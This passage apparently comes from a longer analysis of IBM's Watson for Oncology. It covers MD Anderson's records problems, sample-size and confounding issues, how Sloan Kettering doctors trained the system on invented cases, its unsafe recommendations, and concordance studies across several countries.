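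The commentator Thomas Dinsmore thinks difficult records are a poor excuse. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, he notes that 18 months into the work, after spending $2.5 million on consultants, the team asked for another $14 million to add five types of leukemia. A team that had found the records impossible to use would hardly have done that. Chin gave the auditors other reasons for the lack of outside pilots, including little interest from partner hospitals and slow security reviews.

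This is a good argument against the idea that the records alone stopped the project. But Chin's remark that reading was harder than anyone thought suggests the team may have expanded because it had underestimated the difficulty. The published scores, which are better evidence than anyone's recollections, show that Watson could extract many facts from a cancer record but often failed to put them in order. We can't tell from the scores whether MD Anderson would have kept a system that did both.

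### Language models and the same records

Part of the problem is the amount of text. In *Patient Records to Timelines*, Pandi Selvaraj, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn the records of people with various types of cancer into timelines. Half of the patients had at least 139 documents each. The models were well suited to this because their training text included many ways of writing the same thing, so programmers did not need to write a rule for every abbreviation.

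Software has continued to find it harder to extract timelines from patient records than single facts. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Research unlocks insights into lung cancer evolution from electronic medical records* describes a program adapted to the language of cancer care. Its developers tested it on 1,028 discharge summaries and consultation letters from 120 lung cancer patients. It scored 79.7% for finding statements about how a tumor had changed and 62.0% for placing those changes in time. The second score is close to the one from MD Anderson, but the tasks differed, so the similarity may mean little.

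Results are much better when people have done part of the work in advance. In 2025, a small language model trained specifically for chemotherapy timelines reached an F1 score of 93%. People had already marked every treatment and every date in the notes, and the model had to connect them. Starting from the raw notes is harder, because any treatment the model overlooks will also be missing from the timeline.

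The companies that build such tools do not regard the problem as solved. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reducing Manual Chart Review in Oncology* that current systems struggle to combine fragmented records, so doctors get an incomplete picture unless they go through the charts themselves. A company with a product to sell has some reason to stress the weaknesses of existing systems, but part of the difficulty comes from missing records. If a patient had radiotherapy at another hospital and the letter never arrived, even a perfect system could not put the treatment in the timeline.

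Watson therefore couldn't read records reliably largely because of the technology of its time. A program with today's language models would read MD Anderson's notes much more reliably, but it would then face the problem that Chin called a showstopper.

### Why 10,000 patients are not many

Chin hoped to get not only a good summary of the records but also patterns that no doctor had noticed, such as "subsets [of patients] that respond a certain way" to a drug or suffer a particular side effect. MD Anderson did not have enough patients for that. "You may have 10,000 patients for lung cancer," Chin told STAT. "That is still not a very big number when you think about it."

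The number shrinks quickly once a program looks for patients who resemble the one in front of the doctor. Take eight features that might affect the choice of treatment, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- Is the patient over 70?
- Has the cancer spread?
- Does the tumor have a certain mutation?
- Has the patient had chemotherapy before?
- Did the patient smoke?
- Does the patient have heart disease?
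- Are the kidneys working poorly?
- Can the patient live without help?

Each question doubles the number of groups, so eight questions make 2⁸ = 256 groups. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each group would have about 39. If half of a group received one treatment and half another, the program would compare about 20 patients with 20.

With so few patients, chance can easily hide a real difference. Suppose one treatment keeps 60% of such patients alive and another keeps 50% alive. With 20 patients on each, about 12 would survive on the better treatment and about 10 on the worse one. But the worse treatment would do at least as well by chance nearly a third of the time. To detect a difference of ten percentage points with the reliability medical researchers usually require, the program would need about 390 patients on each treatment, or about 200,000 patients across all 256 groups.

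Real patients are not spread evenly, so some groups would have hundreds of people and many would have none. Eight features are also few for modern cancer care, where a single laboratory report can list many mutations. Fourteen yes-or-no features would make 16,384 groups, more than the number of patients. The shortage of patients is much worse for rarer diseases. By Dinsmore's account, MD Anderson treated only about 300 people a year with the blood disorder that the project started with, so collecting 10,000 would take about 33 years.

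Statisticians can get more out of 10,000 patients than this calculation suggests. If they assume that heart disease lowers a patient's chances by the same amount whatever mutation the tumor has, then every patient in the data helps to estimate the effect of heart disease. With that assumption, 10,000 patients are plenty for many questions about averages. But Chin was looking for groups of patients who respond differently, and the assumption rules out such differences.

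Although 10,000 patients are too few for a computer, doctors can learn from far fewer because they are not trying to discover which drugs work. They get that knowledge from clinical trials and their teachers, and use their patients to learn how to apply it. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's trainers at Sloan Kettering, said in CancerNetwork's *IBM Watson Collaboration Aims to Improve Oncology Decision Support Tools* that the average cancer specialist sees 200 to 400 new patients during specialist training. That may be enough to learn what an expert would do, but it takes many more cases to find out whether the expert is right.

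### Getting more records

The obvious solution, combining the records of many hospitals, was difficult for legal and practical reasons. According to the NIST slides, privacy rules would have required Watson to analyze the Veterans Affairs records inside the department's secure network. Researchers had no index of which medical databases existed or what was in them. Even a publicly funded group that had to share its data on childhood brain tumors would consider a request only after it had finished its own main analyses. Applicants then had to submit a written proposal, get a committee's approval and sign a legal agreement. Chin's team had no network of hospitals supplying it with patient data.

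In 2016, IBM tried to solve this problem by buying Truven, a health data company, for $2.6 billion to gain access to 100 million patient records. That is 500 times the 200,000 patients in the lung cancer calculation, although most of the people in Truven's data did not have lung cancer. Much of the data also came from insurance claims. Claims provide a useful timeline of the drugs an insurer paid for, but they usually leave out how far a tumor had spread and whether it shrank.

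After the purchase, Watson for Oncology was still learning doctors' treatment preferences, not what had happened to their patients. More than a year later, IBM executives told STAT that the system needed more data on real patients before it could find patterns and suggest cutting-edge treatments. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, described using such data to pinpoint the best treatments as a goal for the future.

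The Truven acquisition also went badly as a business. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall* says IBM paid $4 billion in total for Truven and three other health companies, Phytel, Explorys and Merge. It reports that Truven, Phytel and Explorys had been market leaders but shrank under IBM, which did not know what to do with them. This is a critical trade blog's view, but IBM's sale of its health data business in 2022 does not suggest that the records had made Watson a success.

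### When the better treatment looks worse

Even 100 million complete, legible records would not directly show which treatments work, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. They may save an aggressive drug for the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever they receive. A simple comparison with other patients will then make the drug look harmful. Researchers call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving a treatment (its indication) also affects the result.

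The effect can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, doctors give treatment A mostly to high-risk patients and treatment B mostly to low-risk ones.

| | Survived on treatment A | Survived on treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Low-risk patients | 90 of 100 (90%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| All patients | 240 of 400 (60%) | 465 of 600 (77.5%) |

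Treatment A is better for both high-risk and low-risk patients. Yet a program that compares only the totals will recommend B by a wide margin, because B's patients were healthier to begin with.

If the records show each patient's risk, the program can correct for it. Of the 1,000 patients, 400 are at high risk and 600 at low risk. If the survival rates within each group reflect the effects of the treatments, giving everyone A would save 200 high-risk and 540 low-risk patients, or 74% overall. Giving everyone B would save 160 and 510, or 67%. The data therefore show that A is better, but only if the program adjusts for risk and the records of risk are accurate.

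Mistakes in reading the records can undo the correction. Suppose the software misjudges the risk of one patient in five, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, at the same rate for both treatments. The patients it labels high-risk then include 100 of B's healthier patients but only 20 of A's. In that group, 53% survive on A and 65% on B. Among the patients it labels low-risk, 73% survive on A and 83% on B. B, the worse treatment, looks better in both groups, so checking them separately would seem to a researcher to confirm the wrong answer.

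Doctors don't record all the reasons for their decisions. An oncologist may choose a milder drug because the patient looked frail while walking into the room, or because nobody at home could help with side effects. If the doctor writes only "discussed options, will start B", no program can adjust for the reason. Such tacit judgements seriously harm what a machine learns from the records, because they affect both the treatment and the result but are missing from the data. Adjusting for more of the features that are recorded divides the patients into smaller groups, which again leaves too few patients in each.

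Records, like a doctor's own experience, never show how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. A *randomized trial* addresses this by assigning treatments by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. But trials are expensive and usually compare only a few treatments, and many patients differ from those who took part.

Diagnosis is different because the germ causing a patient's pneumonia doesn't depend on what the doctor guessed, and a laboratory can identify it. The hope in the NIST slides of learning from confirmed diagnoses was therefore more realistic than MD Anderson's hope of discovering better treatments, even though laboratories confirm only the cases that doctors choose to test. IBM's main medical product advised on treatment, which is the hardest thing to learn from records.

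Human doctors have the same problem. An oncologist who gave treatment A to the sickest patients would remember that 40% of them died, compared with 22.5% of those on B, and might well lose faith in A even though it was the better drug. Such feedback does not help a doctor improve, even over a long career. Oncologists know which drugs work mainly from trials that other people ran, and Watson already had the literature containing those results.

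## How cancer specialists trained Watson for Oncology

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering told Watson for Oncology what to recommend, so it did not have to work out from patient records which treatments had helped. At first, IBM and the hospital planned to make more use of records. In 2012 the hospital's database, Darwin, covered 1.2 million patients over more than 20 years. The hospital's chief information officer, Pat Skarulis, thought it captured "the thinking patterns of all our experts", according to InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School*. By 2017, however, the product's advice was based on about 100 to 600 patient descriptions for each type of cancer, and on doctors' ratings of treatments for the patients described.

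According to CancerNetwork, Andrew Seidman, a breast cancer specialist and one of Watson's lead trainers, told a conference that the hospital trained Watson as it trained doctors, in "an apprenticeship model". Doctors in training watch experts make decisions, but they also see the patients and sometimes find out what happened to them, whereas Watson received only the decisions.

### Choosing the facts that matter

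The trainers first had to decide which facts about a patient should affect the choice of treatment. For lung cancer, the hospital's lead trainer, Mark Kris, used 14 to 20 of them, such as the size and location of the tumor, its mutations and whether it had spread. Knowing which facts to look for is a large part of a specialist's skill.

Experts seem able to write down which facts a treatment decision depends on. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) found that Watson needed 13 facts to advise on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. The Dutch guideline for the same decision uses nine, eight of which were among Watson's 13. The other five included serious liver or kidney disease and how active the patient was.

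A fixed list of facts does not suit every patient, though. Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein describe a 2014 pilot in which the program was tried by six cancer doctors from the hospital's regional network who had not helped train it. The doctors complained that entering a case took too long because some of the 20 or so facts were irrelevant. Other facts required judgement. In OncLive's *IBM's Watson has Potential Partnership With Oncologists* (2017), Seidman said that Watson needed help to assess how well a patient could tolerate a treatment. The program could prompt for a patient's activity level, but a doctor still had to look at the patient to judge it.

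The trainers had hoped that Watson would extract the facts from patients' notes itself. In 2013 the hospital's president, Craig Thompson, described some early difficulties to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Watson had to learn that neither a scan report "suspicious of lung cancer" nor a father's lung cancer meant that the patient had the disease. Four years later, users still had to enter facts by hand, as Seidman explained in The ASCO Post's *Computer-Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time on Human Aspects*.

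### Rating treatments case by case

The doctors then wrote or selected *training cases*. Each case described a real or invented patient and gave the rating the doctors wanted Watson to assign to each possible treatment. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* defines the three ratings. "Recommended" (green) meant that strong evidence supported the treatment. "For consideration" (orange) meant that the treatment might be a suitable alternative. "Not recommended" (red) meant that the patient had a medical reason to avoid the treatment or that strong evidence counted against it.

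Watson rated the treatments too, and the trainers compared its ratings with their own. If the doctors rated a drug green for a patient with healthy kidneys and red for an otherwise identical patient whose kidneys were failing, but Watson rated it green for both, Watson was giving too little weight to kidney function. Seidman said that when Watson made a mistake, doctors and computer scientists would find out what had gone wrong and make changes. Most disagreements were between green and orange, which Seidman called yellow. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* reports that the trainers dreaded a disagreement between red and green.

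Seidman estimated that it took 5 to 7 minutes to enter all the information Watson needed about a patient. Chief Healthcare Executive and OncLive reported this as the time for each training case. The ASCO Post, which quoted Seidman directly, gave it as the time for doctors who wanted advice on a patient. The estimate is plausible for both, because entering the facts is much the same task.

*Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract on the first lung cancer version, lists 420 invented and 525 real training cases. STAT News' *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that an internal IBM presentation from July 2017 gave case counts for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. If each case took 5 to 7 minutes to enter, one person could enter the ovarian cases in 9 to 12 hours and the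 lung cases in 53 to 74 hours.

IBM ran into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck again when training Watson for Oncology. The trade magazine MM+M put the whole training at about 15,000 hours. Entering the cases would have taken less than 600 hours, even if all eight cancers had had 635 cases each. Most of the time must have gone into other work, such as agreeing on ratings, selecting literature and correcting mistakes.

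It is hard to say how many cases would have been enough. Keikes and colleagues wrote 190 invented cases to cover a single decision about colon cancer, so 106 for all of ovarian cancer looks low. Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, told the company's management that the numbers of cases had been "determined without statistical input".

The program gave no advice for some patients, including people with lung cancer whose tumors had a mutation that drives the cancer's growth and whose disease got worse during treatment. No advice was safer than a guess, but a doctor might particularly want a second opinion on these patients.

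### The bladder cancer session

In 2017, STAT's reporters watched the hospital's doctors train Watson on bladder cancer, and Scientific American republished their account. Five IBM engineers sat across the table from three oncologists, who specialized in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. Within minutes the group had to decide what Watson should recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy.

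One option was to remove the bladder. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said this seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, was not associated with longer survival. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. There was little evidence for either option. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said the radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier. But Watson needed a rating for each treatment, so the doctors kept working through the scenarios. Some had plenty of evidence, while others depended on what the patient would want.

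Suppose the group rated surgery red, mainly because of one surgeon's experience. A doctor at another hospital could not tell from the color whether the rating came from that experience or from large trials showing the treatment was useless. The surgeon's experience could also have been misleading if the patients who had the operation were sicker than those who did not. And if the group rated either option green, green did not always mean that strong evidence supported a treatment.

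### What the ratings left out

Ratings can still pass on real expertise. In 11% of the lung cancer cases in *Beyond Jeopardy!*, doctors had to deal with a tumor that had spread to a critical place before they could start the treatment in the guidelines. An oncologist who rarely sees such patients might miss that step. If a training case includes it, Watson can recommend it for similar patients.

However, the ratings did not include what the specialists had seen happen to their patients. Donahue had presumably treated some patients who did well after the operation and others who did badly, and could have said something about the difference, but Watson received only a color. The trainers planned to add real bladder cancer patients in later sessions, but only to reinforce the ratings by repetition. They did not train Watson to account for whether those patients had lived or died, so it could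 not detect a wrong rating.

A specialist treating an unusual patient may remember a similar one and what happened to them. Watson could compare patients only by the facts on its list. In 2013 Thompson expected Watson to gain the equivalent of 20 years' experience, so that doctors could consult it as they would phone a senior colleague. By 2017 Seidman accepted that consulting Watson lacked the give-and-take of a conversation between two doctors.

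Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, would have benefited from such a conversation. He sometimes asked Watson about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug. Doctors normally use a taxane only when the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, Kang told STAT in an investigation that Scientific American republished. To support its recommendation, Watson showed a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

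Watson for Oncology could pair its advice with a study that tested the recommended drug in a different kind of patient, because the advice came from doctors' ratings and the system searched the literature separately for studies to go with them. The *Jeopardy!* machine, by contrast, based its answers on the passages it found.

The trainers may have had good reasons to give a taxane to some patients with clear lymph nodes, such as a large tumor. But Kang could not ask them, and the study implied a reason that did not apply.

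Doctors in the 2014 pilot had already wanted to know more about how the program scored and ranked treatments, and Zauderer and colleagues wrote that the team planned to tell them. *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System* (2015), an abstract on the product, lists "medical logic" among the information it gave for each treatment. Whatever this contained, it did not answer Kang's question. Even the trainers might not have been able to answer it fully, since doctors are often unaware of the earlier patients who influence them.

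### Invented patients and unsafe advice

In July 2018 STAT News reported on slides that Norden had presented to IBM managers a year earlier. Customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." Norden mostly blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients, and the hospital's recommendations sometimes differed from American national guidelines.

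IBM had given the public a different impression. In spring 2018, John Kelly, a senior vice president, said that Watson had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results". Even after the report, IBM still claimed that it had used real patients' data, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

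Early versions of Watson for Oncology were trained partly on real patient cases. The hospital said that the team began with historical cases but that IBM later found invented ones more suitable. The published numbers fit this account. The total number of lung cancer cases fell from 945 in 2013 to 635 in 2017, as it would have if the team had removed the 525 real cases and added 215 invented ones. The team may not have replaced every real case, because Seidman said in September 2017 that some of the training cases were real.

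The hospital gave two reasons for switching from patient records to invented cases. Standards of care change quickly, so an old record may show a treatment that is no longer the best one. Invented cases can also cover a wider range of treatments than the hospital's own patients had received. These are good reasons if the aim is to teach a program what experts would do today.

But doctors who invent patients may leave out the details that make real ones confusing. An expert who made up a case of endocarditis from a dirty needle might not think to add a cat bite. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT News that someone should check whether the invented data represented anything realistic.

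Relying on one or two doctors per cancer may have been a bigger problem. In the MYCIN test, outside experts rated some of the Stanford specialists much higher than others, and the quality of Watson's advice could likewise depend on who trained it. The bladder cancer session had three specialists, which is better but still a small part of a large hospital's staff.

STAT described only one of the dangerous recommendations in detail. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a prominent "black box" warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

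The warning is in print, so a lack of clinical experience does not explain this mistake. A single MYCIN-style rule would have prevented it. Perhaps no training case combined this drug with severe bleeding, or the program gave bleeding too little weight. A program that learns from examples can easily miss a rare exception unless someone supplies an example of it or adds a rule.

The hospital said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. It added that the mistake showed the importance of testing, and that the product was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. The slides did not mention harm to patients, and Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed. IBM called the criticism "not an accurate or timely representation" and pointed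 to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers.

IBM's point about the timing was fair, since the slides were a year old. Some independent evidence also favors the product. In 190 colon cancer cases, Keikes and colleagues found that Watson never suggested chemotherapy that the American guidelines did not support. But they chose to study the decision about chemotherapy partly because the guidelines on it were clear, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

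Norden had proposed that IBM either add more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or base the advice on standard guidelines and identify Sloan Kettering's preferences separately. The second option would at least have let doctors like Kang see whether a surprising recommendation came from a guideline or from Sloan Kettering.

### Why updates took so long

IBM had promoted Watson as a way to keep up with new research. Kris gave an example in The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*. Lung cancers with a mutation in the EGFR gene usually respond to the drug erlotinib, but a recent conference abstract had shown that tumors with one rare form of the mutation do not. Kris did not expect every oncologist to know this, but he thought Watson's data could include it.

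Watson for Oncology could store an abstract reporting a new finding without changing its advice. Someone at the hospital had to notice the finding, decide which patients it affected and train the program accordingly. In 2017 Kris said that guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation. A doctor who heard the talk could treat the next patient differently. Watson "doesn't turn around on a dime like that", Kris said in the investigation that Scientific American republished. "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases."

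Entering the cases was probably not the slowest step. If half of the 635 lung cancer cases described patients with metastatic disease, one person could re-enter that half in about 26 to 37 hours. The specialists also had to agree on the new ratings, and the engineers had to check that the changes had not made other recommendations worse.

*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports updates every one to two months, which fits IBM's 11 releases in a year. That is quick for software that depends on committees of doctors. However, not every update would have included the latest findings, and Norden's slides listed slow adaptation to new research among the product's faults.

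Kelly told The ASCO Post in *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* that Watson had once taken 6 to 9 months to learn about a new cancer and now took about 30 days. Yet in the same year, STAT's reporters described the bladder cancer training as taking months. Kelly may have been counting only part of the work.

### An "unapologetic bias"

Some foreign hospitals turned the product down because it reflected the preferences of a few American doctors. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, denied any bias and said the amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. But Seidman defended the bias, calling it "very unapologetic" in an interview that Scientific American republished.

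Seidman said the trainers followed clinical evidence where it existed. But some patients would never have qualified for a clinical trial, and for others nobody had run one. In those cases, Seidman considered the hospital's vast experience "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". He thought doctors who had seen few patients with a rare cancer should be able to benefit from it.

Someone has to decide how to treat these patients, and a specialist usually has a better basis for that decision than a doctor who has never seen the disease. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. Without Watson, generalists with little or no cancer training would have chosen the treatments themselves.

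But experience is a poorer substitute for a randomized trial than Seidman suggested, because confounding by indication can mislead even an oncologist who has treated thousands of people. It is probably more reliable for things that show up quickly, such as side effects.

Doctors also needed to know whose experience Watson's advice was based on. At Jupiter, one physician told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". A doctor who believes this will give too much weight to advice that reflects the opinion of one or two specialists in New York.

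Watson occasionally did better than its trainers. "Sometimes we realize, 'Watson got that one right and we got it wrong,'" Seidman said, according to Chief Healthcare Executive, although the doctors' choice was still better most of the time. A program can do better than the doctors whose ratings it learned because doctors sometimes overlook things. If they have rated a drug red for every patient with failing kidneys, and then miss the kidney result in one long case, a program that applies their earlier ratings consistently will still rate the drug red. It cannot correct a mistake they make every time, because it will have learned the same mistake from them.

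## How often Watson agreed with doctors, and what agreement shows

Watson for Oncology's advice reflected the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so hospitals elsewhere needed to know whether it suited their own patients. Most tried to find out by measuring *concordance*, the share of cases in which a system's advice matches the doctors' choice. In a typical study, researchers entered into Watson the details of patients whose treatment a tumor board had already chosen. They then checked whether Watson listed the board's choice as green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), or did not list it at all.

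Most studies counted both green and orange ratings as agreement, which made the agreement rate much higher. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gachon Gil Medical Center, the first South Korean hospital to adopt Watson. Watson recommended the cancer team's choice (green) for 27 of them, or 41.5%. It rated the team's choice a possible alternative (orange) for another 30, which brings the total to 57 of 65, or 87.7%.

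Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 23 studies of Watson and advised readers to check how each one had defined agreement. These are some of the studies for which they give both rates:

| Place and cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India: breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
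| Gachon Gil, South Korea: stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Gachon Gil, South Korea: colon and rectum | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| China: non-small-cell lung | 310 | 34.5% | 85.2% |
| China: breast (chemotherapy) | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| Qingdao, China: stomach | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |

The two rates are easy to mix up. Oehring and colleagues contrast the 87% for colon and rectal cancer at Gachon Gil with 48.9% in a larger Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, could extract only a green count from the larger study. The 48.9% is therefore probably comparable with Gachon Gil's green rate of 46.4%, which is only slightly lower.

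Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Their headline figure of 81.5% agreement covers only 1,807 of those patients, and it doesn't match their counts by cancer stage, which give 84%. For all 2,463 patients, they could calculate only how often the doctors' choice was green, which was 52.7%. The seven studies with complete data give the clearest breakdown. Among their 1,738 patients, the doctors' choice was green for 55%, orange for 29%, red for 10% and missing from Watson's list for 6%.

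### From 93% in India to 33% in Denmark

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in India, where S.P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's treatment recommendations with their tumor board's for 638 breast cancer patients. Andrew Norden of IBM was a co-author. The first results, in 2016, showed 90% agreement overall, 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. No mixture of 80% and 45% can average 90%, so these figures can't all have been calculated in the same way. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), the full paper by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, reported 93% agreement overall and 86% for the most advanced stage.

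Agreement between Watson and the board rose from 77% to 93% after a second blind review of the cases in which they had disagreed, according to *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020). On those figures, about 100 of roughly 150 disagreements disappeared. A second review is reasonable because treatments change, and it is unfair to compare a current program with decisions that doctors made some time ago. But if the board reconsidered only the disagreements, the rate could only go up. Some of the other 490 or so decisions might have moved away from Watson's advice if the board had reviewed them too.

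*Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) summarizes the medical informatics researcher Enrico Coiera's further objections to the Manipal study. He said the team had left out many patients and had not adequately described what they entered into Watson or what came out.

Excluding patients can raise the agreement rate considerably. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues excluded 63 stomach cancer patients because Watson did not cover their cases. Watson agreed with the doctors on 128 of the other 235, or 54.5%. If the 63 patients for whom Watson had no advice had counted as disagreements, the rate would have been 43%.

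Other Chinese results varied widely. In one study of 362 patients that Oehring and colleagues list, agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer. In another, of 302 breast cancer patients, agreement was 77% for treatment after surgery but 27.5% once the cancer had spread. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) reports the most carefully designed Chinese study, which followed 250 new patients in Shanghai. The tumor board and the doctors running Watson chose treatments without seeing each other's choices, and agreed in 91% of cases. However, the study excluded patients who refused treatment according to the guidelines and those Watson did not support, which removed some of the most likely disagreements.

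Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson on 31 invented patients, agreed with its advice in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. The advice was somewhat similar to Danish practice for another third of the patients and completely different for the rest. The result was never published as a study, but Tupasela and Di Nucci interviewed people involved. Counting somewhat similar advice as agreement might have doubled the rate, and with so few patients, chance could have moved it by 15 points or more in either direction. But one of the doctors called the advice for a third of the patients "seriously flawed", and a strict definition of agreement probably doesn't explain that.

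Few of the early studies were independent. As of September 2017, according to Scientific American, all but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff among the authors.

### A blind comparison in Bangkok

A concordance study treats the doctors' choice as the right answer. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. IBM paid for the study, and several IBM staff were authors. Another author was Edward Shortliffe, the main developer of MYCIN, and the study's design resembles the MYCIN test of the 1970s.

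The researchers paired the treatment each patient had received with one of Watson's green options, which gave 313 pairs for breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer. In 166 pairs the two treatments were identical. A panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
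| Equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel therefore rejected Watson's option in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the doctors' own treatment in 47 (15%). Watson did worse, but the panel rejected the doctors' choices often enough to show that they were an unreliable standard for judging Watson's. In one case, doctors had given a patient with a large breast tumor only a hormone-blocking drug, but the panel thought the patient needed the chemotherapy Watson recommended.

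The test was slightly uneven. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which favored its doctors. Two other decisions probably helped Watson. The researchers included only patients for whom Watson's options were available in Thailand, and they left out pairs where Watson gave several green options that all differed from the doctors' choice. The panel met in 2019 to judge treatments from 2017 and 2018, so some choices on both sides had gone out of date.

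### Why Watson and the doctors disagreed

Choi and colleagues give a reason for each of the 38 stomach cancer patients whose treatment was not green. In 19 cases the Korean team chose S-1, a chemotherapy drug that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. In 11 more, Watson recommended drug combinations that Korea's national insurance did not cover for patients with that type of tumor. Three patients could not afford the drug Watson recommended, three wanted to join a clinical trial, and in two cases Watson had failed to take account of the patient's medical history. (The paper also describes an S-1 regimen as unknown to Watson. That is hard to square with the 87.7% rate, which leaves only eight patients whose treatment was neither green nor orange.)

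Korean practice, insurance or cost accounted for 33 of the 38 disagreements. A hospital can list the drugs its country approves, pays for and normally uses, and a program can store that list. In Qingdao, 55 of the 107 disagreements were over combining the drugs S-1 and oxaliplatin. Tian and colleagues calculate that agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9% if Watson had offered this combination.

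IBM could make such changes quickly. The Shanghai team sent eight suggestions in 2017, and IBM acted on six, some in the same month. But adding local practice makes Watson less useful to the doctors who supplied it. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson program at Bumrungrad, told STAT that the hospital's oncologists did not need Watson to show them treatments they had just supplied: "this treatment is our own treatment, we know that."

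National guidelines explain some disagreements too, though often both Watson and the doctors were following them. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, found that the Gachon Gil team's choices fitted the American guidelines for 97% of patients, and Watson's for about 90%. Yet Watson marked the team's choice green, meaning recommended, for only 46%. The guidelines allow several treatments for the same patient, and Watson and the team ranked them differently.

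Age and other illnesses are harder to deal with. In Shanghai, doctors avoided chemotherapy after surgery for people over 80, but Watson recommended it, so IBM added an age limit. In Korea, Watson was more cautious than the doctors and would not recommend the drug oxaliplatin for colorectal patients over 70, because it can damage the nerves. An age limit is easy to store, but some people of 82 could tolerate chemotherapy and some of 68 could not. Aikemu and colleagues accept that doctors should assess the health of such patients carefully. Doctors learn from experience to judge a patient's strength partly by looking, and Watson probably did lack that skill.

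The two Korean cases in which Watson overlooked the patient's history are also closer to clinical judgement. One patient's cancer had returned after responding well to a drug combination. The team wanted to use the same drugs again, but Watson recommended something new. The other patient had a single tumor in a bone, which the team wanted to treat with radiation, while Watson recommended drugs. In Qingdao, surgeons operated on 11 patients with advanced cancer after earlier treatment, although Watson advised against surgery at that stage. The study cannot show whether the surgeons used good judgement based on experience or were too optimistic.

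Experience may help a doctor raise the subject of joining a trial, but the doctor can find out whether a patient wants to join only by asking. In 2012 IBM imagined a Watson that would take account of a patient's plans, such as a daughter's wedding, but the product ranked treatments without any conversation about what the patient wanted.

Some of Watson's advice was out of date or wrong. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to recommend older treatments for colorectal cancer, and in Shanghai it still listed a drug for use after surgery when the guidelines no longer recommended it. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer at Bumrungrad, it proposed a combination treatment that the panel considered too toxic at that age. Better maintenance would have fixed the first two problems, but the third could have come from a missing rule or a lack of judgement.

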